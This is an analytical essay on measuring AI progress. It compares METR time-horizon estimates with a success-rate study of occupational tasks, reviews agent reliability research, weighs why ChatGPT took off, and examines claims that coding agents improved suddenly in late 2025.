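| Source of the curve | Slope per tenfold length | Success on a task ten times as long as one with 60% success | Doublings of the time horizon needed to go from 10% to 90% on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | varies | 0.6% | 4.5 |
| METR's tasks, single model | about −2 | 17% | 7 |
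| METR's tasks, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | −1.08 | 34% | 14 |
| MIT study, April | −0.31 | 52% | 47 |
| MIT study, July | −0.27 | 53% | 54 |

METR's early estimates were that the horizon doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, if a single model's curve has a slope of −2, success on a task would rise from 10% to 90% in roughly two and a half to four years. On the July trend, the same rise would take about 12 years for tasks of an hour and a half. A wave on METR's tasks is therefore three to five times as fast as the tide, but a worker would still have years in which AI did the task some of the time.

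### The same data on METR's scale

Progress in the MIT results looks very fast when expressed as a time horizon, even though the success rate on tasks of any given length was rising by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year. In the April version, the length of task that the best models completed half the time rose from 3 or 4 hours to a week in about 15 months, and the length they completed 70% of the time rose from one minute to one hour. A trend line through all the quarters showed the time horizon doubling every 3.8 months, toward the fast end of the range that METR had reported.

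The same progress can correctly be described as gradual when measured by success rates and sudden when measured by the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Raising success on a task from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 2 with each tenfold increase in task length, that gain multiplies the horizon by 1.6. If they fall by only 0.31, it multiplies the horizon by 20, because success declines so slowly with length that a slight improvement on all tasks lifts much longer ones past 50%. If success did not fall with length at all, the smallest improvement could move the horizon from nothing to infinity. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

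The revision shows how unstable the horizon can be. Between April and July, the estimated doubling time fell from 3.8 to 2.7 months, which suggests much faster progress, even though the estimated annual gain in success rates fell slightly, to between 7.9 and 10 percentage points. The horizon also depends heavily on the standard the work must meet. In the April data, models from mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours if the work had to be minimally sufficient and nine minutes if it had to match an average worker's. METR put the horizon of the best models of that time at 8 to 15 minutes.

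### Why the two curves differ

The July data include 5,755 evaluations of computing and mathematics tasks, and their slope is −0.29, almost as flat as the average. Subject alone therefore can't explain the difference, even though software might be expected to have steeper curves because small errors can break code.

Mertens and colleagues think that the form of the tasks matters more. METR's tasks include finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, where the result is either right or wrong. Most of the MIT assignments have many acceptable answers. The researchers suggest a mathematical model in which a task of length T contains N₀ × T^γ critical steps, all of which must go right. The slope is then −γ/σ, where σ measures the variation in how many steps an AI model can complete before a fatal error. A flat curve would mean that longer tasks contain few additional critical steps.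 That is plausible for much written work. In a plan for a training program, for example, a weak paragraph on the budget doesn't spoil the section on mentoring, whereas one wrong line of code can stop software from running.

Lenient grading could also produce a flat curve. *Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, a commentary on the April version, suggests that graders may have grown tired or more charitable when grading the longer assignments. It adds that someone still has to check a "minimally sufficient" legal brief, which uses up much of the time saved.

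The 700-word limit makes this worry more serious. Few people would take a week to write 700 words, so an answer to a week-long assignment can be little more than an outline of the work. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit should have lowered scores on long tasks and made the curve steeper, and they note that 84% of answers stayed below 600 words. Their argument holds only if graders marked thin answers down. Graders saw no human answers for comparison, so the study can't show whether they did.

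METR does not appear to have replied to the study, but its November 2026 update is relevant to the same point. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff were judging work they might have used themselves, whereas the MIT graders had to imagine a manager's reaction. The comparison is loose, because designing an evaluation is research and probably harder than a typical O*NET task.

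Mistakes in estimating task length would also flatten the curve, because they would mix short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues calculate that graders would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. They consider errors that large implausible, though smaller ones could explain part of the gap.

METR's steep curves also have weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, and the critical part of the curve rested on 14 samples. METR (2026) acknowledges that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Success rates are also nearly flat across METR's own tasks below half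 an hour, the range Fithian identified.

The tasks may also be unlike real software work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a commentator's calculation, and it concerns how long the horizons are, not how fast they grow. But it suggests that neither a benchmark of programming problems nor a survey of short written answers shows the length of project that AI can complete in a real organization.

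The form of the tasks is probably the main reason for the gap, because that explanation fits what happens when errors can or can't spread from one step to the next. Lenient grading probably widens the gap, though by an unknown amount.

### What a flat curve can hide

The MIT results do not show that AI improves gradually at each task, because a smooth average can hide jumps at individual tasks. A rise in the average success rate from 60% to 70% could mean that one task in ten went from certain failure to certain success while the other nine stayed the same. A worker who does fifty different tasks would notice gradual change, but one who does mainly one task could be taken by surprise. To rule this out, researchers would have to test successive generations of models repeatedly on the same assignments, and neither version of the study reports such a test.

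When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, models also take less time to go from a given success rate on short tasks to the same rate on long ones. With task length doubling every 2.7 months, they reach that rate on a task ten times as long nine months later. They reach it on an eight-hour task about a year and a half after a five-minute one. On METR's tasks, that gap would be roughly two to four years. If employers in many occupations required the same success rate, gradual improvement across tasks could make AI useful for a wide range of work within a short period.

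Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the gradual change "gives us time". How much time depends mainly on how many failures a user can accept. If the July trend for tasks of an hour and a half continued, the success rate would reach 80% in early 2027, 90% in 2029 and 99% around 2036. A user who needs 99% would therefore wait about nine years longer than one who needs 80%. On METR's steeper curve, the extra wait would be two or three years.

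Mertens and colleagues' own projections are similar. In April they expected success rates of 80 to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029, and in July 88 to 97% by 2030. They call these upper bounds, since growth in computing power may slow. That label is doubtful, because the trend covers only 15 months and the newest models in the study came out in August 2025, before METR measured a further acceleration in Anthropic's models. The models also had to answer in a single piece of text, whereas agents can look things up, test their work and correct it. On the other hand, the researchers supplied all the information each task needed, which employers often can't do.

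### Getting it right every time

A user can't tell from a 70% success rate whether a system will succeed at the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

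Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results. They calculated twelve measures of reliability from these tests.

One of these is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts at a task. If two systems both average 80% accuracy, one that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task on four attempts out of five scores 0.36.

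Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. The combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models still did worse when given the same instructions in different words.

Other aspects of reliability did improve. Recent models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, their confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so users still couldn't use it to decide which answers to check. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find the errors.

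Part of the slow progress may come from how the researchers measured it. A system that always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency. When it begins to succeed half the time, its score on that task falls to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the system always succeeds. Models that start to solve harder tasks can therefore look less reliable while becoming more useful. Most models also already scored close to the maximum for handling tool failures and changed formats, which left little room for the combined score to rise. Rabanser and colleagues add that they used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each.

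Even on very easy questions, AI models are better at answering correctly once than at answering correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a set counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated attempts and all four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

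Most of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get all four variants right, with one attempt at each, only 89% of the time. The scores are also a poor measure of how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial.

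The exam is more informative about the differences between models. In a comparison of 12 models, every one got at least 98.5% of the families right when it had several chances, but when they had to be right consistently, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A user who can recognize a correct answer and try again would hardly notice the difference between the weakest model and the strongest. For a company that wants to run the same task thousands of times without checking the results, the weakest would be useless, while the strongest might be good enough for work where occasional errors do little harm.

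Longer reasoning closes only part of the remaining gap. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with these than with text. A company that needs a system to read labels or count items in photographs may therefore have to wait for a better model, while one that works with text can already improve reliability somewhat by paying for more computation.

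## Was ChatGPT more capable, or only easier to use?

Two AI models can score about the same on average and still differ greatly in how useful people find them. ChatGPT is the most famous example, if its developers are right. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it trained the model.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and sold developers access to it. The model had learned only to continue text, so it didn't always answer questions. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that users had to write elaborate prompts with examples. GPT-3 received a lot of press coverage but took about two years to gain a million users (Thompson, 2022, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*). Sam Altman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that copywriting was the only field in which developers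 built real businesses on it. Some developers also chatted with the model on a page meant for testing prompts. OpenAI had considered making a chatbot before it began selling access, but didn't think the model was good enough.

In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, which it had trained on people's ratings of answers so that it would follow instructions. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

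OpenAI finished training a stronger model, GPT-3.5, early in 2022 and offered developers versions of it under other names. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out. Most people therefore first used the better model and the chat window at the same time.

Work on ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from late 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. Schulman noticed that people who get an answer usually want to ask a follow-up question. To train the new model, OpenAI had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It mixed these with InstructGPT's training data, converted into dialogue, and then had people rank the model's replies. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT and described the differences in method as slight.

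In August 2022 OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and its staff lost interest in a chatbot based on the weaker model. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialized products, then returned to it in November after those failed to catch on among its own employees. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. He came to think that people who saw GPT-4 and the chat interface together would feel a computer had passed the Turing test, so he preferred to release the interface first, with GPT-3.5. OpenAI put ChatGPT online on November 30 as a free "research preview".

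### What people at OpenAI expected

Few of the early testers were excited, according to accounts that differ in detail. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tried the chatbot and liked it, but that "no one really raved about it". The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) puts the number at about 50 and says roughly 10% of them used it every day. Two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman remembers about 200 testers whom the company had to pay. These may have been separate groups.

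The 10% was a better sign than it seemed, because a product that one person in ten wants to use every day could have an enormous audience. But the sample was too small for a precise estimate. Even if the testers had been chosen at random, which they were not, five out of fifty would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

The night before ChatGPT's launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, who later became head of research, recalled on a podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that only about five answers were acceptable and that the company was still deciding whether to go ahead.

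Two accounts of the staff's bets differ. In the betting pool described on Willison's weblog, nobody guessed more than 100,000 users. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, but one person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. A million people signed up within five days, at least 20 times what most people in the poll had guessed.

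Accounts also conflict on whether Altman expected the growth to last. He told Stratechery that usage fell every night and reached a higher peak every day, and that by the fifth day he knew what was coming. But Andrew Mayne, who hosts the podcast and was at OpenAI at the time, remembers Altman saying at the company's Christmas party, after several weeks of growth, that interest would die down.

### How much better was the model?

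Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven in early 2023 that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors. Schulman added that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference. Altman has said that developers had access to the model for about ten months before ChatGPT's release, and that he had expected one of them to build something like it.

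The ten-month figure applies to GPT-3.5 in general. The version most like ChatGPT was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with reinforcement learning on people's preferences. Schulman told Patel that a model of this kind came out only shortly before ChatGPT, and that adding a chat window to it would have come "decently close". It wrote well, including poetry, but was worse at getting facts right and knowing its own limits. Developers could also have turned an earlier version of GPT-3.5 into a good chatbot, but this would have taken several rounds of training and correction. So they had most of what they needed for ten months, but had a model close to ChatGPT only briefly before its release.

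Researchers outside OpenAI later compared ChatGPT with text-davinci-003, and most of their results support Leike and Schulman. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The two were about equally good at most tasks, and ChatGPT's model was worse at reading comprehension and at labelling parts of speech.

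For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), raters compared answers to 805 instructions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to text-davinci-003's 52.9% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. The test could detect a real improvement, since the same raters preferred GPT-4 to text-davinci-003 almost 70% of the time. However, the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Without that limit, it won 89% of comparisons in a similar test, but an AI model judged that test, and both people and AI judges tend to favor longer answers.

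ChatGPT did better on factual accuracy. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked the models for biographies of 183 people, split the answers into single statements and had people check each one against Wikipedia.

| Comparison | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won, short answers | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| Statements in biographies supported by Wikipedia | 42.5% | 58.3% |
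| Biographies the model declined to write | 0.5% | 14.2% |

Declining to write about obscure people raises the accuracy score by removing the hardest cases. But if ChatGPT had written the biographies it declined and got every statement in them wrong, its score would still have been about 50%. Its refusals can therefore explain at most about half of the improvement, and the rest came from more accurate answers.

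All three studies used versions of ChatGPT from 2023, and OpenAI had updated it several times by then, so the original November 2022 version may have been somewhat better or worse. The studies also tested only single questions or instructions, although ChatGPT was designed for conversations.

### What each explanation predicts

A chat window alone does not seem to have been enough to attract the public, because earlier chatbots had one and did not do as well. OpenAI showed a chatbot at Microsoft's 2022 developer conference, and according to The Verge it drew almost no interest. That is weak evidence, because a conference demonstration is not a public launch. A better comparison is BlenderBot 3, which Meta put online for Americans in August 2022. It was free, had a chat window and used a model with about as many parameters as GPT-3, but it never attracted an audience comparable to ChatGPT's.

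BlenderBot's failure also counts against the idea that people came to ChatGPT mainly because it was free. So does the fact that most of ChatGPT's testers didn't use it every day, though they paid nothing or were even paid. Still, a fee would probably have kept many people from trying ChatGPT in its first week. Developers paid for GPT-3 by usage, which doesn't suit someone who only wants to see what a model can do.

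BlenderBot's model was not good at practical tasks. Schulman told Patel something similar about LaMDA, Google's chatbot model. He thought it was very good at conversation, but that people used it mostly for fun, such as having it play a character, and that it couldn't help them rewrite a computer program. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on a lot of code as well as ordinary text. Google had not opened LaMDA to everyone, so nobody knows how popular it would have been.

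Training on dialogue may have made a large difference that these tests missed. Liam Fedus, another of the model's developers, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect, and Schulman said that users could get what they wanted "by going back and forth". If half of the answers are acceptable, as in Sutskever's test, and each attempt is independent, a user who can try again will get an acceptable answer within two attempts 75% of the time and within three attempts 88% of the time. ChatGPT's attempts seem to have been at least partly independent, since OpenAI warned at the launch that the model might claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user slightly reworded the question.

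Because ChatGPT was trained for dialogue, it should beat text-davinci-003 by more over a whole conversation than on a single answer. The studies above cannot test this. Schulman guessed that the older model would have come close with a chat window, which suggests that the difference was moderate. The training also changed some of the model's habits less than its designers wanted. Leike said that they had aimed for a model that asks a follow-up question when a request is unclear, but OpenAI admitted in the launch announcement that ChatGPT usually guessed instead.

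The argument that ChatGPT crossed a capability threshold is mostly about accuracy. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT was "maybe slightly above threshold" because it made fewer things up. If this was the main reason for its success, people should have started using ChatGPT because they could finally trust it. But about four in ten of the statements in biographies it wrote had no support in Wikipedia, and critics soon pointed out its errors. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that early users were comfortable with checking its answers. Earlier that year, InstructGPT had made a larger improvement, cutting the rate of made-up information from 41% to 21% on a different test, without attracting a rush of users, though OpenAI had never offered that model to the general public.

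A level of accuracy that was unacceptable for scientific writing may have been good enough for many of the things people did with ChatGPT. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in the same month as ChatGPT and withdrew it after it produced false research. ChatGPT also made many errors, but OpenAI did not present it as a scientific authority, and a false statement matters little to someone who wants a poem or a draft of an email.

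Schulman also thought that people learned from one another how to use ChatGPT and what to use it for. Growth of this kind should start in particular groups and speed up as examples circulate, and ChatGPT's growth did. Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours, and Turley at first thought this was a local fad that had started on a Japanese forum. Schulman remembers screenshots of conversations filling his Twitter feed. The first week's million users were only about one in 5,000 of the world's internet users, so their number is much better evidence of how fast the news travelled than of how useful the product was to an ordinary person.

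But people share examples only if the product does something worth sharing, so this explanation can explain how fast ChatGPT grew, but not why the growth began. It also weakens the comparisons with other chatbots. Granovetter's model of crowds showed that almost identical products can have very different results when people copy one another, so BlenderBot may have done worse partly because of bad luck.

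The last explanation is that OpenAI itself had prevented an earlier success. For a long time, its rules prohibited many of the chatbots that developers might have wanted to make. If these rules were the main obstacle, chatbots from companies that didn't depend on OpenAI should have become popular first. Meta's did not, but its model was weaker, which could also explain the result. Altman and others have argued that developers missed an opportunity, since nobody had built a ChatGPT in ten months. The rules undermine this argument, because some developers may have seen the opportunity but expected OpenAI to refuse permission.

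### A threshold in capability or in access?

None of the six explanations seems sufficient alone, but together they suggest that ChatGPT depended on two changes that happened at different times. The first was a gain in capability. The original GPT-3 would probably have failed as a chatbot for the general public. Ye and colleagues found that it often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as "Answer", and OpenAI had judged it not good enough. By early 2022, GPT-3.5 was much closer. It is unclear exactly when a model first became good enough, and the date was not inevitable. Schulman has said that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*.

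The second change was in access, and it explains most of what happened in November. Millions of people would have found GPT-3.5 worth trying months earlier, but only developers could easily use it. The launch removed that barrier for everyone at once, so two years of progress reached the public in a week. OpenAI already had GPT-4 in August, and it was far more capable than ChatGPT, but it had no effect on the public that year because hardly anyone outside the company could use it.

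ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that use can jump without a matching jump in capability, but poor evidence that models crossed a particular level of capability in November 2022. Chen said on OpenAI's podcast that no single level of capability makes a model useful for everyone. This fits the testers' behavior, since a few talked to the chatbot all day while most could do without it. The final improvement in the model may still have had a small effect on ChatGPT's popularity, because developers had text-davinci-003 for too short a time to show whether it could have become as popular.

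Whether dialogue training counts as a gain in capability depends on the test. Ye and colleagues tried several prompts for each dataset and kept the three that worked best, so every model was tested as if an expert were using it. In such a test, a model that needs careful instructions can score as well as one that works with a casual request, and the training seems to add almost nothing. But someone who words a question badly and then objects to the answer will see a big difference between the two models.

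But a test with ordinary users and their own questions is as legitimate a measure of capability as one with expert prompts. By that measure, some of the training did raise capability. The gain in factual accuracy certainly counts. Min and colleagues gave both models the same plain request, so a better website could not have produced the gain. The chat window, free use and open registration changed only access. Leike and Schulman were right about the benchmarks, but ChatGPT was easier to use partly because the model had learned a skill that those benchmarks were not designed to measure.

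## Did coding agents cross a threshold at the end of 2025?

Three years after ChatGPT, many programmers reported another sudden change, this time in coding agents. Researchers were testing the models and timing programmers in the same period, so there is more evidence to check the claim against than there was for ChatGPT.

The first popular AI tools for programmers suggested the next few words or lines of code as the programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected them. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why this test fails and fix it", and works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, changing some code or running the tests. A program around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were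 among the best-known harnesses at the end of 2025.

Someone using code completion can catch each mistake as it appears, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work, so small errors matter much more.

### What programmers reported

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, made the best-known claim that coding agents had crossed a threshold. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He attributed the change to the models' higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity.

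In October, Karpathy had still called the excitement about agents "exaggerated", according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). He estimated that he did about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete in November, and about 80% with agents in December, according to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*. His main example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes without help. He said the job would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier.

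Willison dates the change to November. In January, Willison (2026) credited it to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 wasn't released until December 11. The introduction to Willison's later collection of posts on the subject lists GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-5.2.

The change was also hard to see at first. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, published the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Willison (2025) described using the model for a large programming job over the weekend. When his early access ran out, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

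Other programmers agreed that something had changed, but they did not always agree on when. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the releases of November and December "the tipping point where AI got really good at generating code", according to LeadDev. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on a mathematician's blog, describes two large improvements, in the summer of 2025 and around the turn of the year. Its writer estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding work in August and about 60% after the second improvement. One microblog post, *Anthropic releases Opus 4.5*, says there was "no more step change" in the new model, but its writer had not tried it.

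### What the tests showed

The table compares these models with the ones released just before and after them. The index scores come from Epoch AI. The time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, and from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's later corrected figures. METR tested the Codex-Max version of GPT-5.1.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | 50% horizon, older tasks | 50% horizon, newer tasks (95% interval) | 80% horizon, newer tasks |
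|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 2.0 hours | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 2.9 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 4.8 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | – | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | – | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
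| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | – | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |

On the Epoch index, Opus 4.5 scored the same as GPT-5 had in August. The top score rose by 5.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger model released the same day as GPT-5.2. At the earlier trend of 14 points a year, it would have risen by 4.8 points over those four months, so the industry as a whole was improving at about its earlier rate.

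Anthropic's models improved faster, rising from 144.4 with Opus 4.1 in August to 155.0 with Opus 4.6 in February, a pace of 21 points a year. A programmer who used only Claude would have seen faster progress than the index's top score shows, partly because Anthropic was catching up.

Coding benchmarks also improved moderately. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. GPT-5.2 solved 80.0% of its tasks and GPT-5.1 solved 76.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the scores were 55.6% and 50.8%. Failures on the first test fell from about one task in four to one in five, which is useful but far from the difference between not working and working.

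METR's time horizons at first seemed to show a jump. In November, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly below its later estimate in the table, and called it "on-trend". Opus 4.5 came out less than a week after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. In *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, Huckins (2026) reported that Opus 4.5 had far exceeded the earlier trend, though the estimate was very uncertain.

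Most of that jump disappeared when METR changed its tasks in January. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, to 5.3 hours (a figure that was later corrected). As a result, the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell from 2.1 to 1.5. METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have predicted a ratio of 1.8 for models released that far apart, so the new figures put Opus 4.5 slightly below the trend extended from GPT-5.

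The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest jump. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, according to a reply from METR's side to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Because the models are tested on the same tasks, differences between them are more certain than the intervals suggest.

The success rate on a typical task also seems to have risen gradually. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that it would complete about 67% of tasks that take a person two hours. If the curves for earlier models had the same slope, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, would complete about 37% and GPT-5 would complete 61%. Most of the year's improvement on such tasks therefore came before the date Karpathy gives.

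If Karpathy's claim is about reliability, the 80% horizon is a better test of it. METR first put this figure at 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The corrected figure is 49 minutes. The later models in the table stayed close to an hour, except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached about 90 minutes in February 2026.

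The biggest rise in the table came after December, with Opus 4.6, but even that rise is doubtful. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the model's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when the calculation leaves out publicly available tasks. Four optimization tasks accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those four tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

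Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight types of curve with four measures of AI capability. It found that three of the measures accelerated in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, and that the fourth did not accelerate. The analysis could easily have missed a new change in trend in November 2025, because it had only about five months of later data.

### Did programmers get faster?

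The tests measure what agents can do alone. METR also ran randomized trials to find out whether AI saved programmers time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for.

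Before the trial, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. But they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Programmers' own reports are therefore poor evidence of how much time agents save.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It used the same basic design but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

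| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but neither interval from the second trial rules out a slowdown. The evidence that AI's effect improved is stronger than the evidence that AI had begun to save time. If we treat the first trial and the returning developers as independent samples, their results differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual if nothing had changed.

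These estimates are hard to trust because developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. One developer compared the old way of working to "trying to get across the city walking". The lower pay probably also put some people off.

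METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate, since the missing people and tasks were probably those where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% after a correction deliberately chosen to favor AI. Even that would be much smaller than the speedup in Karpathy's example, from a weekend to 30 minutes.

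The published results cannot show whether the improvement happened in November or December, because METR gives only one estimate per group for the whole trial, which began more than three months before Opus 4.5 came out. Splitting the tasks by date would leave fewer tasks in each period and widen confidence intervals that already include zero. It would also be hard to separate the effect of better models from the effect of developers' growing reluctance to work without them.

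A later survey also can't show whether the rise was sudden, because it compares only two dates a year apart. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Respondents had used coding agents for an average of seven months, so many of them must have started well before December 2025.

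The survey also asked how much AI sped up people's work, and the median answer was 3 times. METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Its example is a dashboard that a researcher can now build quickly but that doesn't matter much to the project.

### Other reasons agents may have seemed to improve suddenly

Better harnesses could make an agent more useful without any change in the model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the improvement between April and December 2025 to two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and argues that METR's tests miss this gain. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither beat METR's own simpler harnesses, at least with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

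On other tasks, the match between model and harness mattered a lot. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published scientific results, Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code but only 42% in a harness the testers had built. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in the testers' harness than in Claude Code. The testers were not sure why. If Opus 4.5 was unusually good at using Claude Code, its users could have seen a jump that didn't show up in tests with another harness. Fowler likewise credited the combination of model and harness.

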